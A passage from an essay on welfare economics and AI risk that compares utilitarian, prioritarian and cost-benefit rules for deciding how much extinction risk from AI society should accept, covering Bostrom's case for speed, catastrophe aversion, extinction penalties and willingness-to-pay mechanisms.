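AI could create the same problem. Suppose two people with log utility both have a utility of 6 today. AI will make one of them 20 times richer, raising their utility to 9, and cut the other's consumption by 94%, lowering their utility to 3.2. Each is equally likely to be the winner, so both have an expected utility of 6.1 and the ex ante rule recommends AI. But with the square root, the rule ranks the final distribution below the status quo whoever wins, so society would go ahead knowing for certain that it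 would regret the result. The ex post rule and the expected EDE would both reject AI.

Fleurbaey rejects the ex post rule because it overrides what people want even when nobody ends up worse off than anyone else, as in the gamble that doubles consumption. To avoid both problems, he asks for a rule that meets three conditions:

- If one policy leads to a better result than another in every possible case, society prefers it.
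- If a policy gives everyone the same utility as everyone else in each case, society respects their shared preference about the risk.
- If there is no risk and everyone is better off under one policy, society prefers it.

From these conditions, Fleurbaey proves that society must rank policies by their expected EDE. The proof replaces each possible outcome with the equal distribution that society finds just as good. This makes no outcome better or worse, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Everyone now faces the same gamble, so society must follow their shared expected utility, which is the expected EDE.

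This version seems the most defensible of the three for a risk that falls on everyone. It still violates the Pareto principle in the example of the winner and the loser, where both people want the gamble, but it does so because one of them is certain to end up much poorer than the other. The ex post rule's violation in Example 1 can't be justified this way.

A drawback of the expected EDE is that people whom the decision can't affect may change the answer. In the society where everyone would accept a 7.7% risk to double consumption, adding one past person with a lifetime utility of 4 for every living person lowers the cutoff to 5.4% with the square root. With 13 past people for every living person, the cutoff falls to 4.1%, and as the ratio grows it approaches 3.9%, the ex post figure. If society includes everyone who has ever lived, the expected EDE loses most of its advantage over the ex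 post rule.

Leaving out the dead is hard to reconcile with the rule, even though it seems odd for historians' estimates of life in ancient Rome to affect AI policy. *Inequality aversion and separability in social risk evaluation* (2013) shows that a rule of this kind can ignore the utilities of the dead only if it is utilitarian or takes a special multiplicative form. That form allows any degree of aversion to inequality, but only if people's utilities stay within certain limits.

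### What is it worth to save a life?

Governments already compare small risks of death with money, usually through cost-benefit analysis, which adds up what people would pay for each change. Adler, Hammitt and Treich (2013), in *The Social Value of Mortality Risk Reduction*, compare this practice with utilitarian and prioritarian rules. They measure how much social welfare rises when one person's chance of survival, p, rises slightly. If death has a utility of zero, whatever money the person leaves behind, the answers are:

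- cost-benefit analysis: u(c) / (p × u′(c))
- utilitarian sum: u(c)
- ex post prioritarianism: φ(u(c)) − φ(0)
- ex ante prioritarianism: φ′(p × u(c)) × u(c)

The table applies these formulas to people with the utility function from Example 2. Values are scaled so that someone with average consumption and almost no chance of dying from other causes has a value of 1. The last column is for someone with the same consumption but a 50% chance of dying from other causes.

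| Rule | Consumption 0.5 | Consumption 1 | Consumption 3 | 50% chance of dying anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-benefit analysis | 0.21 | 1 | 10 | 2 |
| Utilitarian sum | 0.83 | 1 | 1.11 | 1 |
| Ex post, square root | 0.91 | 1 | 1.05 | 1 |
| Ex ante, square root | 0.91 | 1 | 1.05 | 1.41 |
| Ex ante, logarithm | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

In cost-benefit analysis, cutting the rich person's risk is worth 48 times as much as cutting the poor person's by the same amount, mostly because the rich person can more easily spare the money. The utilitarian sum reduces the ratio to 1.33, and the prioritarian rules reduce it further. Ex ante priority with a logarithmic function exactly cancels the effect of wealth, and a more concave function would value cutting the poor person's risk more than cutting the rich person's.

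Few governments value lives by wealth. Adler and colleagues note that agencies almost always use one value of a statistical life for everybody, and that officials rejected a higher value for airline passengers even though the passengers would have paid for the regulation and benefited from it. A proposal to use a lower value for older people in American air-pollution rules also provoked a backlash. But most of the rules above do not imply a single value for everyone. The ex post rule comes close when a is near zero, since it then counts every life as 1. It also gives almost no weight to extra consumption, so under this rule society would never start the AI.

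Under cost-benefit analysis, the value of saving someone also rises with their other risks of dying, as Hammitt and Treich (2021) report in *Fatality Risk Regulation*. A person who will probably die anyway has less reason to save money, and so will pay more for a better chance of survival. Ex ante prioritarians reach a similar result because they think a person with a 50% chance of dying has poor prospects, and so a stronger claim to help. The ex post rule gives no such advantage. It adds up people's utilities in the outcomes where they live and where they die, and a small improvement in their odds shifts the same amount of probability between those outcomes whatever the odds were before. This difference matters for AI because the old and the sick might gain most from medical progress.

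### Bostrom's case for speed

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) argues that priority for the worse off favors building superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, sooner than utilitarianism does. He considers only people who are already alive. Because about 170,000 people die every day, he compares launching a superintelligence to operating on a patient who will otherwise die.

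In Bostrom's simplest model, people have 40 years left to live on average. A successful superintelligence would keep everyone's risk of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the alternative is never to build it, launching raises life expectancy as long as the chance that everyone dies is below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. If AI adds only 20 years, the limit is 33%. The 97% figure also assumes that a year of life in the distant future is worth as much as one today. With a discount rate of 3%, which he uses in several later models, it falls to 44%.

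If safety research lowers the risk over time, the question becomes how long to wait. Let m₀ and m₁ be a person's annual risk of dying before and after a successful launch, and r the rate at which research reduces the risk of catastrophe. Without discounting, a person should wait until that risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

Suppose a launch today would carry a 20% risk, which falls by a tenth each year. Someone with 60 years left should want to wait about four years, and someone with 40 years left about eight months. Someone with ten years left should want to launch at once, because they might die while waiting for a safer system. The sick are in the same position as the old, and the poor and miserable have less to lose. Prioritarians give extra weight to these people, so Bostrom concludes that the best launch date is probably earlier on a prioritarian view.

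This argument applies to people's prospects before the launch, so it supports only some kinds of prioritarianism. Suppose half of society has ten years left, half has 60, and everyone discounts the future at 3%. If they were offered a 1,400-year life expectancy now or never, the old would accept a risk of up to 76% and the young up to 34%. The utilitarian cutoff is 55%. With the square root, the ex ante rule and the expected EDE raise it to 58%, as Bostrom's argument implies, but the ex post rule lowers it to 35%. A prioritarian who cares most about how people end up could therefore accept all his points about the old and the sick and still want a much safer system.

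Bostrom argues that people in poor countries have, on average, fewer years left to live than people in rich countries, and so less time to wait. Poor countries have younger populations, which might favor waiting, but this only narrows the gap in remaining life expectancy. As with Jones's argument about income, this helps the case for speed only if the benefits reach the poor.

### Who is worse off, the young or the old?

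The length of a person's life can itself affect how well off they are. Bostrom considers four ways to take it into account:

| What makes a person better off | Who gets more priority | Effect on the best launch date |
|---|---|---|
| More years still to live | The old and the sick | Earlier |
| More years already lived | The young | Later than otherwise |
| A longer life in total | People whose whole lives will be short | Earlier in rich countries, unclear in poor ones |
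| Reaching about 70, with little gain afterwards | The young | Much later |

He rejects the idea that years already lived should lower a person's claim. Suppose a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old have a genetic disease that will kill each of them at 30, and there is only one dose of a treatment that would let either live to 50. It seems wrong to give the 10-year-old the dose on the grounds that he has lived fewer years. The total length of a life is more plausibly what matters, and that would be the same for both. This view also explains why many people would rather save a 20-year-old than a 70-year-old if both would otherwise die next year.

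In rich countries, people around 80 may have the shortest total lives if life expectancy keeps rising at recent rates. A child born today can expect to benefit from decades of medical progress, while a 100-year-old has already lived longer than most children will. Far more people are younger than 80 than older, so giving priority to those with the fewest total years mostly moves weight away from the young and favours an earlier launch. High infant mortality makes the pattern harder to work out in poor countries.

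The last view in the table, which Bostrom calls the "full cup", reverses the argument for speed. It holds that a person has had most of what life offers by about 70, and that further years add little. Most of the promised 1,400 years then lose their value, though a better quality of life would still count. The young become the worse off because a catastrophe could stop them from reaching 70, while the old have little to lose. This can change the cutoffs drastically. If a 30-year-old can already expect to live 37 of the 40 years until 70, and AI offered only the certainty of reaching that age, that person's cutoff would be 7.5%.

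Bostrom thinks the full cup idea rests on confusing age with the illness, pain and loneliness that often come with it. He asks why life should stop being valuable at 70 if AI restored youth and health. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This is good evidence that many old people want to go on living, but weaker evidence about the value of living for centuries, since the patients were deciding about a single year. One could reject a sharp limit at 70 and still think that the tenth century of life matters much less than the first.

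People also care about one another. A grandfather with little time left may prefer a later launch for his granddaughter's sake, while she may want an earlier one for his. Bostrom expects these concerns to roughly cancel out. On a prioritarian view, they might justify a slightly later launch, because giving extra weight to the old also gives weight to the younger people they love.

### The critics

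Some readers objected to a footnote in which Bostrom lets the probability of doom stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. By the same arithmetic, they argued, it would be acceptable to kill 97% of people at random so the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. Bostrom replied in an online discussion that he had not meant to call a 97% risk acceptable, only to show that life expectancy rises up to that point. The simple model leaves out distribution and the diminishing value of extra years. He added that a lottery over who dies would give people equal chances but radically unequal outcomes, which some egalitarians oppose. Ordinary prioritarianism is not enough to support that reply, because its ex ante and ex post rules both value the lottery the same as an equal risk that everyone dies together. Of the three versions, only the expected EDE ranks the lottery lower.

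Other critics said that most people care about humanity's survival as well as their own. He agreed, and said he would not argue that counting only existing people is the correct view. He sees it as one part of a more plausible view whose implications are worth working out. An analysis that counts possible future generations would be a separate project, which he might never finish.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström criticises this defence as a motte-and-bailey tactic, in which an author advances a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. Bostrom can always say that the recommendations follow from an assumption he does not fully share, but policymakers may act on them anyway. Bostrom's paper says that its analysis does not on its own support any particular policy, though its practical summary recommends moving quickly towards the capability, then being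 ready to slow down before full deployment.

Häggström also objects that Bostrom mostly counts people's well-being instead of what they want. He expects that the average person would turn down living to 1,000 if it came with even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse. The Australian survey, in which half refused a 1% risk despite the promised benefits, suggests that he is right about many people. Bostrom notes that people's stated preferences can differ from their interests, for example because they have different beliefs about the risk or misunderstand what would be good for them. Häggström regards overriding those preferences as paternalism. Ex post prioritarianism is open to a similar complaint, because it can forbid a risk that everybody wants to take.

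His main complaint is that the paper never mentions consent. He thinks requiring everyone on Earth to agree might go too far, since it would amount to a ban, but he would ask for at least a solid majority of the world's population. When another critic complained that the surgery comparison ignored the patient's wishes, Bostrom answered that one can study the harms and benefits of a choice without settling who should make it. That answer is reasonable for a calculation of life expectancy, but less convincing for an argument that gives extra weight to the old, the sick and the poor, because the case for going faster on their behalf is weak without evidence that they want this.

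## Is a risk that kills everyone together worse than separate risks of the same size?

Suppose ten people each have a 10% chance of dying, either because a lottery will pick one of them to die or because there is a 10% chance that all ten will die together. Jones concedes at the end of his working paper that his planner treats these two kinds of danger as equally bad, although many people feel that extinction is worse. If they are right, his cutoffs may be too high.

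Any rule that depends only on individual prospects must give the same answer as Jones's planner, because in both cases ten people each face a 10% chance of death. The utilitarian sum depends only on each person's own probabilities, not on whether the deaths coincide. Under the Pareto principle, if all ten people care only about their own survival, they are all indifferent between the dangers, so society must be indifferent too. Ex post prioritarianism also ranks the dangers equally, because it scores each person separately before adding up the scores.

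### Two people, three patterns of death

Suppose two people each face a 50% chance of death. Their deaths may be independent, as if each tossed a separate coin. Exactly one of them may die, with a single coin toss determining which. Or a single toss may determine whether both live or both die.

| Criterion | Independent deaths | Exactly one death | Both or neither | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
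| Expected number of deaths | 1 | 1 | 1 | Tie |
| Fairness of chances: each person's risk | 50% | 50% | 50% | Tie |
| Inequality of outcomes: chance that only one dies | 50% | 100% | 0% | Both or neither, independent, exactly one |
| Aversion to mass death: chance that both die | 25% | 0% | 50% | Exactly one, independent, both or neither |

People who dislike unequal outcomes and people who dislike mass death rank the patterns in opposite orders. Changing the probabilities while keeping the expected number of deaths at one would not resolve this disagreement, because lowering the chance that both people die by one percentage point also lowers the chance that both live by one point and raises the chance that only one dies by two.

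Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, give one example where people avoid a shared risk and one where sharing it seems better. The American president and vice president do not fly together, so that one crash can't kill both. But the economist Thomas Schelling argued that a family of four choosing among four planes, one of which they know is defective, should all take the same plane. Each member has a 25% chance of dying either way, but if they fly separately, one of them is certain to die and leave the other three grieving. The cases differ because a surviving vice president can run the government, whereas surviving family members would grieve. Extinction would leave nobody to grieve, which counts in favor of the shared risk, but also nobody to carry on, which counts against it.

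Among the prioritarian rules, the expected EDE ranks a shared risk as better than separate risks of the same size, as Schelling's family does. With the square root, it treats the certain death of one person in ten as equivalent to a 19% chance that all ten die, because 0.9² = 0.81. This is a serious drawback of a rule that otherwise handles shared risks well, because few people would accept nearly twice the risk of extinction to make sure that nobody dies alone.

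### Diamond's objection and Harsanyi's reply

In 1967, Peter Diamond objected to Harsanyi using a fourth pattern, in which Ann is certain to die and Bob is certain to live. Suppose society is indifferent to which of the two dies. If it ranks lotteries by expected utility, it must also be indifferent between condemning Ann and tossing a coin to decide who dies, since the coin only mixes two outcomes it ranks equally. Diamond thought the coin was better because it gives Ann a chance of surviving. He concluded that society should not have to follow expected utility, even if individuals do.

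Harsanyi replied in 1975 that people who choose for society should meet at least the same standards of rationality as people who choose for themselves. He also doubted that a lottery has value in itself, and argued that even if it did, the accident of birth has already given everyone an equal chance of being Ann or Bob. The argument about birth is weak, since it would excuse almost any favouritism. The appeal to rationality is stronger. Once a coin toss has selected Ann to die, society again faces a choice between her certain death and a new toss, so a society that always prefers tossing would never stop. Diamond's supporters can answer that Ann has already had her fair chance, but then society has to take account of chances that no longer exist.

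Whoever is right, the objection doesn't show that extinction is worse than separate deaths. It concerns people with unequal chances, and in the society of ten everyone has the same chance of dying under both dangers. Rheinberger and Treich point out that rules that apply Diamond's idea to each person's expected utility are always neutral about whether people die together.

### Why equal risks can make catastrophes more likely

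The decision analyst Ralph Keeney showed in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) that a preference for equal risks conflicts with an aversion to catastrophe. Suppose one worker faces a 10% risk of death and another a 30% risk, independently of each other. If they share the dangerous work so that both face 20%, the expected number of deaths stays at 0.4. But the chance that both die rises from 3% to 4%, and the chance that neither does rises from 63% to 64%. A society that judges policies by the number of deaths and prefers the equal risks must be willing to accept a higher chance of two deaths in exchange for a higher chance of none. A society averse to catastrophe would reject that trade and leave the risks unequal.

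The conflict depends on the risks being independent. For example, if one coin flip decides which of two people dies, both have the same chance of dying, but they never die together. *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* (Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich, 2017) extends Keeney's result to risks that depend on each other and derives conditions under which a stronger correlation makes a risk more catastrophic.

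*Equity Axioms for Public Risks* (Fishburn, 1984) examines six equity conditions for a society of two and works out which of them can hold together. *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks* (Keeney and Winkler, 1985) distinguishes two kinds of equality, a fair process for distributing risk and an equal distribution of the eventual deaths. An AI catastrophe that kills everyone is equal in both senses, so any special objection to extinction has to rest on something other than equality.

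### A rule that is averse to catastrophe

A society that wants its own attitude to shared risk has to give up part of the Pareto principle. Bommier and Zuber (2008), in *Can preferences for catastrophe avoidance reconcile social discounting with intergenerational equity?*, keep the principle for independent risks only. They also require society to treat all generations alike and to ignore the utilities of the dead when it makes new choices. If individuals and society both maximise expected utility, society must then use either the plain sum or

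W = (1/ε) × [1 − (1 − εu₁)(1 − εu₂) … (1 − εuₙ)],

where ε is a constant other than zero. A positive ε means aversion to catastrophe, and a negative one means that society prefers people to share the same fate. The full Pareto principle would leave only the sum.

In the society of ten, let each person's life have a utility of 1 and let ε be 0.1. The first survivor then adds 1 to the social total, the second 0.9 and the tenth 0.39, for a total of 6.5. The certain death of one person lowers the total by 0.39, or about 6%, so society prefers it to a 10% chance of extinction. Now suppose AI would double everyone's consumption, and each person would accept up to a 7.7% risk of death for this. Society would accept a risk of at most 4.5%, so at a risk of 6% it would refuse a gamble that all ten people want.

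A drawback of this caution is that each additional life counts for less as the number of survivors grows. With the same ε, a hundredth person would add only 0.00003, so ε would have to be tiny for a population of billions. Bommier and Zuber apply the formula to generations, treating each as one person. They also acknowledge that a catastrophe-averse society would rather sacrifice the last generation for certain than give the last two generations an even chance of existing.

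The society also gives less weight to later generations. In the standard utilitarian case, the discount rate equals the chance p that the world ends in each period. With a positive ε, it is p + (1 − p)εu. If p is 0.1% and εu is 1%, the rate is about 1.1%, eleven times the actual danger. The worst outcome for this society is that only a few generations ever live, and they go without to save for descendants who never exist. Aversion to extinction can therefore work against concern for the distant future.

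### Do people want society to avoid catastrophes?

Most surveys suggest that people do not consider deaths worse when they happen together. Of the 19 results that Rheinberger and Treich list, 13 show a preference for accepting catastrophes, 3 show a preference for avoiding them, and 3 are mixed. In one study of the London Underground, 20% of respondents thought 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents, while 67% thought the separate accidents were worse.

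Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott (1982) asked people whether a group of 100 should lose one unidentified member for certain or expose every member to an independent 1% risk of death, which would leave a 26% chance of two or more deaths. According to Rheinberger and Treich, 100 of the 118 respondents preferred the certain loss. But when other researchers repeated the study, 42 of 53 people preferred the separate risks.

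The wording can also reverse the result. When psychologists asked people to choose between two responses to a disease that threatened 600 people, 72% chose to save 200 for certain over a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When they described the same options in terms of deaths, 78% chose the gamble.

These surveys are poor evidence about extinction. Most cover accidents that kill fewer than 1,000 people, after which society carries on much as before. People are also insensitive to the number of deaths, so they may accept large accidents without having thought through whether such accidents are better. Bommier and Zuber mention evidence that many people would want society to avoid catastrophe when the risk is as large as the end of the world. They also report that Fishburn found this attitude especially appealing if the fate of humanity were at stake.

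### Does evolution give society a reason?

Growiec and Prettner suggest that people may accept a higher risk of their own death than humanity should accept of extinction, because reproduction can make up for individual deaths. They cite the economists Arthur Robson and Larry Samuelson, who argue that evolution favours greater aversion to risks that strike a whole population at once than to separate risks of the same size.

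A shared risk slows a population's long-run growth more than separate risks of the same size because populations grow by multiplication. Suppose half the members of each generation leave one child and half leave three, independently of one another. The population doubles every generation and is about 1,000 times larger after ten. Now suppose everyone leaves one child in a bad generation and three in a good one. After five of each, the population is only 243 times larger, although the number of children per person still averages two across generations. If the shared risk kills everyone, the difference is far greater. A population that faces a 10% chance of extinction in each generation has only a 0.5% chance of lasting 50 generations, however fast it grows in between.

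This evolutionary argument could explain why a risk of extinction seems worse to many people than an equal risk to each of them separately, but it doesn't show that they are right. Natural selection favors whatever leaves more descendants, and people reject many of the impulses it may have given them, such as hostility to strangers. If people are strongly averse to dying together, a sum of their utilities should count that aversion like any other preference, but its evolutionary origin gives it no extra weight. The argument rests on the fact that a population can recover from losing a tenth of its members but not from losing all of them, and that fact might matter in its own right.

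Growiec and Prettner say that any extra social weight on extinction would add to the discount rate, and they test a range of rates. This works if the extra discount applies only to a future with a steady yearly risk from AI. If it also applies to the future without AI, it can make society accept more risk. In Jones's second model with γ = 2 and faster growth alone, raising the discount rate by one percentage point increases the cutoff from 4.9% to 5.5%, because society then cares less about the future it stands to lose. A separate penalty on extinction would represent the same concern more clearly.

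### Later generations and a penalty on extinction

The loss of all later generations is the most obvious reason to treat the two risks differently. If separate risks kill one person in ten, the other nine can still have children, whereas extinction leaves no descendants. People who think only of their own survival leave this out of their cutoffs. Mejean, Pottier and colleagues (2020), in *Catastrophic climate change, population ethics and intergenerational equity*, suggest that when extinction is possible, the most relevant choice may be between present consumption and the mere existence of future generations. In Jones's models, however, counting future people lowers the cutoff for AI only if they would gain proportionally less from AI than people today, for instance because ordinary growth would have made them rich anyway.

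A society can include such a concern by adding a penalty, D, to the ordinary loss of life. Let S be each person's utility in the status quo and A their utility if AI succeeds, with death at zero. Society is indifferent when (1 − p)A − pD = S, which gives a cutoff of

p = (A − S) / (A + D).

With no penalty, this is the individual cutoff. In the gamble that doubles consumption, S is 6 and A is 6.5, so a penalty of 6 per person lowers society's cutoff from 7.7% to 4% without changing anyone's own cutoff. In the second model with γ = 2, a penalty equal to all the welfare people would have without AI lowers the cutoff from 4.9% to 2.5%, or from 29% to 17% if AI also halves mortality.

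The penalty also shortens the period of AI use that the utilitarian sum recommends in Examples 1 and 2:

| Penalty, relative to the utility lost if everyone died today | Society's cutoff for doubling consumption | Example 1 | Example 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7% | 5.4 years | 5.6 years |
| One tenth | 7.0% | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| One third | 5.9% | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| Two thirds | 4.8% | 0 | 1.1 |
| Equal | 4.0% | 0 | 0 |

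In Example 1, the most cautious group wants to stop after 2.4 years, and a penalty of one third makes society stop even earlier. Whether this is acceptable depends on what the penalty represents. If it represents the interests of future people, the three groups don't speak for everyone affected, so their agreement that this is too early is not decisive. If it represents only a planner's distaste for mass death, it is much harder to justify the planner overruling all three groups.

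There is no agreed way to set the size of the penalty. Rheinberger and Treich describe an attempt by the American judge Richard Posner, who put the cost of extinction at $336 quadrillion by valuing each of 12 billion lives at $28 million, a figure he deliberately inflated to reflect the horror of extinction. The US Environmental Protection Agency valued a life at about $8 million when Rheinberger and Treich wrote. Relative to that value, Posner's figure implies a penalty of 2.5 times the ordinary loss, which would lower the cutoff for doubling consumption to 2.3%.

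Society may also count the same concern twice. A person who would accept a 7% risk of dying alone, but only a 3% risk that everyone dies, has already included a penalty for extinction in the lower figure. If a survey asks about extinction and society then adds its own penalty for the same reason, the cutoff will be too low. Asking each person about both risks would show how much of the penalty their answers already include.

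## What does adding up willingness to pay recommend?

Adding up utilities requires a scale common to everyone, and every scale so far has been open to dispute. Cost-benefit analysis measures each person's stake in money instead. A person's willingness to pay is the most money they would give up for a change, such as a lower risk. The analysis adds up what the winners would pay for a policy, subtracts what the losers would need in compensation, and recommends the policy if the result is positive.

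### A risk that nobody can opt out of

People can buy different amounts of bread, but everyone lives with the same level of AI catastrophe risk. Economists call a good public if one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can be kept from using it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* calls these properties non-rivalry and non-excludability. National defence is the usual example. A public bad is a harm with the same two properties, and extinction is a nearly pure case. Because nobody can buy a lower risk for themselves alone, market prices are a poor guide to what people would pay for safer AI.

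### Samuelson's rule

In 1954 the economist Paul Samuelson worked out a rule for how much of a public good a society should provide. Everyone benefits from the same unit of a public good, so society should add up what the unit is worth to each person and compare the total with its cost. *Pure and Impure Public Goods* explains that private goods also fit this rule. A shopper's loaf of bread is worth nothing to anyone else, so the sum has only one term, which is what the loaf is worth to the shopper.

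In Jones's first model, a further year of AI use brings growth worth g × c to a person with consumption c. To bear the year's extinction risk δ, the person needs δ × v(c) × c, where v(c) is the value of a year of life. Samuelson's rule says that society should continue until the differences add up to zero:

Σ cᵢ × (g − δ × vᵢ(cᵢ)) = 0.

All these amounts are annual sums that a survivor would pay or receive for life. Suppose at some level of AI use, two people would each pay $2,000 for more and a third would need $3,000 to accept it. If the two gave the third $3,500 between them, all three would gain from the increase. When total willingness to pay is negative, a similar bargain to use less AI would benefit everyone. No such bargain is left when the total is zero.

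When incomes are equal, c cancels out, and the rule requires the average of v(c) to equal g/δ, which is 10 in the examples. In Example 1, where the groups differ in risk aversion, this happens after 4.0 years, at a total risk of 4.0%. Maximizing the utilitarian sum would mean continuing to 5.4 years. The table shows what one person in each group would pay per year of further use at these two points, if average consumption today is $40,000.

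| Group in Example 1 | After 4.0 years | After 5.4 years |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 | +$2,160 | +$2,370 |
| γ = 2 | +$300 | −$660 |
| γ = 3 | −$2,460 | −$5,790 |
| Total | 0 | −$4,080 |

After 5.4 years, the gains and losses balance in utility but not in dollars. Everyone is 71% richer by then, and an extra dollar gives the most cautious group only a fifth of the utility it gives them today. Making up for the same loss of utility therefore takes five times as many dollars for them, compared with 1.7 times as many for the log-utility group. Very cautious people attach large sums to survival partly because an extra dollar adds so little to their utility, and the rule adds up those sums without adjusting for this.

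### A dollar means more to the poor

Example 2 has three groups with the same γ of 2 and different incomes. The next table shows their stakes at the start, again per year of AI use.

| Consumption today | Worth of the growth | Payment needed to bear the risk | Net willingness to pay | Weight | Weighted amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $2,000 | $500 | +$1,500 | 4 | +$6,000 |
| $40,000 | $4,000 | $2,400 | +$1,600 | 1 | +$1,600 |
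| $120,000 | $12,000 | $24,000 | −$12,000 | 1/9 | −$1,333 |
| Total | $18,000 | $26,900 | −$8,900 | | +$6,267 |

As fractions of the middle group's consumption, the net amounts are about +0.04, +0.04 and −0.30. Their sum is negative from the start and falls further as people get richer, so the rule recommends no AI use, although two of the three groups want it. The rule would recommend starting the AI only if the annual risk were below 0.67%, which is close to the rich group's limit of 0.5%. The utilitarian sum would recommend starting it at any risk below 1.9%.

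The rich could pay the other two groups $3,100 to give up AI and still come out far ahead. If they did, nobody would have reason to complain. But the decision passes a cost-benefit test even if the rich pay nothing, in which case the poor lose the growth. Bergstrom (1993), in *Benefit-Cost Analysis and Distortionary Taxes*, calls the summed rule fundamental, but adds that in most public decisions neither option is better for everyone. In such cases a positive total means only that the winners could compensate the losers.

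The two rules disagree because incomes are unequal. The utilitarian sum recommends running the AI for 5.6 years, while Samuelson's rule recommends never starting it. If the three groups shared their total income equally, they would all want to stop the AI after about half a year, and both rules would recommend that.

A government can correct for this with distributional weights, which multiply each person's dollars by the utility that one more dollar would bring them. Net willingness to pay then becomes g × c × u′(c) − δ × u(c). This is the person's gain in utility minus their expected loss, so adding it up gives the utilitarian sum again. In Example 2, the weights are 4, 1 and 1/9, and the AI runs for the full 5.6 years. At that point, a rich person would have to be paid almost $54,000 a year to accept further use, while a poor person would pay only $1,700 a year for it.

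Someone has to choose the weights. If they are inversely proportional to consumption, AI use in Example 2 lasts half a year. It lasts 3.1 years if consumption is raised to the power of 1.5, and 5.6 years if it is squared, which matches a γ of 2. Weights based on income would not change the result in Example 1, because incomes there are equal. To get from 4.0 back to 5.4 years, a planner must weight people differently according to their tastes. That requires comparing their utilities, which measuring in money was supposed to avoid.

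Agencies that use one value of life for everybody already apply a partial weight. If every life in Example 2 were valued at the middle group's rate, the cost of the risk would fall from $26,900 to $7,200 and the total would become positive. But the growth would still be counted in unweighted dollars, two-thirds of which go to the rich.

Example 2 probably overstates how differently rich and poor people value life. Lashkari's *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* cites estimates that a 1% rise in income raises the value of a statistical life by 0.5% to 1%. In Jones's framework this implies a γ between 0.3 and 0.8, whereas Example 2 assumes 2. If the figure is exactly 1%, a year of life is worth six years' consumption to rich and poor alike. The total at the start is then +$7,200 instead of −$8,900, and all three groups want AI. But v(c) would stay at 6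 however rich people became and never reach 10, so society would run the AI until extinction was practically certain. The estimates may describe how today's rich differ from today's poor, but they are a doubtful guide to people many times richer than anyone is now.

### Paying to avoid a risk and being paid to accept it

A person's wealth limits what they can pay to avoid a risk, but nothing limits the payment they might demand for accepting one. The table gives both amounts for someone with γ = 2 who consumes $40,000 a year.

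| Risk of death | Most they would pay each year to avoid it | Least they would take each year to accept it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $2,300 | $2,600 |
| 5% | $9,200 | $18,500 |
| 10% | $15,000 | $80,000 |
| 14% | $18,300 | $1.7 million |
| 15% | $18,900 | No amount is enough |

The last row follows from the ceiling on utility. No sum would make a risk above 14.3% acceptable to this person, or a risk above 7.7% acceptable to someone with γ = 3. With log utility, some sum would always be enough, though it may be enormous.

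For small steps the two measures nearly agree, so it makes little difference which one society uses to decide on one more year of AI. For a single large gamble, the choice of measure can decide the outcome. Suppose AI offers one person from each group in Example 1 a 55-fold rise in consumption at a 10% risk of extinction. If AI needs everyone's consent, its two supporters could together offer the person with γ = 3 more than $4 million a year, and that person would still refuse. If AI goes ahead unless its opponents pay the supporters to give it up, the person with γ = 3 would pay at most $4,900 a year, while the log-utility person alone would want about $760,000 a year. In this example, cost-benefit analysis therefore supports whichever outcome the law treats as the starting point.

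There is a good case for requiring consent, since people do not normally have to pay their neighbours not to endanger them. But some of the world's eight billion people would surely accept no payment, however large, and including them in the sum gives each of them a veto. Adding up only what people would pay to avoid the risk removes the veto, but then people's wealth limits how much their lives count.

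### Would people tell the truth?

These totals assume that everyone reports their stake honestly. If a government asks people what AI is worth to them but never charges them, they can exaggerate for free. In Example 1, after 2.4 years, the person with γ = 3 wants to stop, while the other two would together pay $2,980 for further use. The cautious person can end AI use by claiming to need that much in compensation. The log-utility person has an incentive to exaggerate in the other direction, and if both do, the total no longer measures what further use is worth to the group.

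If the government charges people what they say AI is worth to them, they will free ride by understating its value and hoping that others pay. Samuelson concluded that no decentralised market or voting system could be relied on to find the right level of a public good.

The Swedish economist Erik Lindahl proposed giving each person a personal price for the public good, set so that everyone wants the same amount. Enthusiasts pay more per unit, and opponents receive money. People can still lower their own price by hiding their enthusiasm, and with a risk of extinction, there may be no such prices even if everyone is honest. Suppose a person with γ = 3 in Example 1 received an extra $2,000 of annual income for each year of AI use. Their preferred period would rise only from 2.4 to 2.6 years. At $8,000 it would fall to 2.3 years, because the payments make them richer and so give them more to lose.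 The log-utility group would want either no AI or far more than 2.6 years, whatever the price, so no set of Lindahl prices can make the two groups want the same amount.

In the 1970s, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves designed taxes that reward honesty. Everyone reports how much going ahead is worth to them, and society goes ahead if the total is positive. Anyone whose report changes the decision pays a tax equal to the net loss this causes the others. With one person from each group in Example 2, the rich person's −$12,000 overturns a decision that the others value at $3,100, so the rich person pays $3,100. Reporting −$50,000 would not change the tax, and someone who valued stopping AI at less than $3,100 would lose by exaggerating enough to stop it.

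The scheme fails if people collude. If the poor and the middle person each claimed that AI was worth $20,000 to them, AI would win by $28,000. Neither would have changed the decision alone, so neither would pay anything. The proof that people will report honestly also assumes that paying the tax does not affect how much they value the outcome. That is reasonable for a footbridge, but not when the tax is a large part of someone's income. A person who truthfully reports that no compensation is enough would stop AI for everyone and owe a tax equal to the whole world's net gain from it, which nobody could pay.

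### How much to spend on safety

Willingness to pay can also guide spending on making AI safer, which may be a more practical question than when to stop. In his 2025 paper, Jones assumes that AI will be developed and that an extinction risk will materialise once, after ten years. Until then, society can spend money to lower it. In his baseline, the risk is 1% without any spending. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and a full year's GDP would remove a quarter. He also values the average American's remaining life at $10 million, or 180 years of consumption, sets γ to 2, and gives future generations no weight. Society should keep spending until an extra dollar is expected to save only a dollar's worth of life.

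| Change from the baseline | Best spending each year, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
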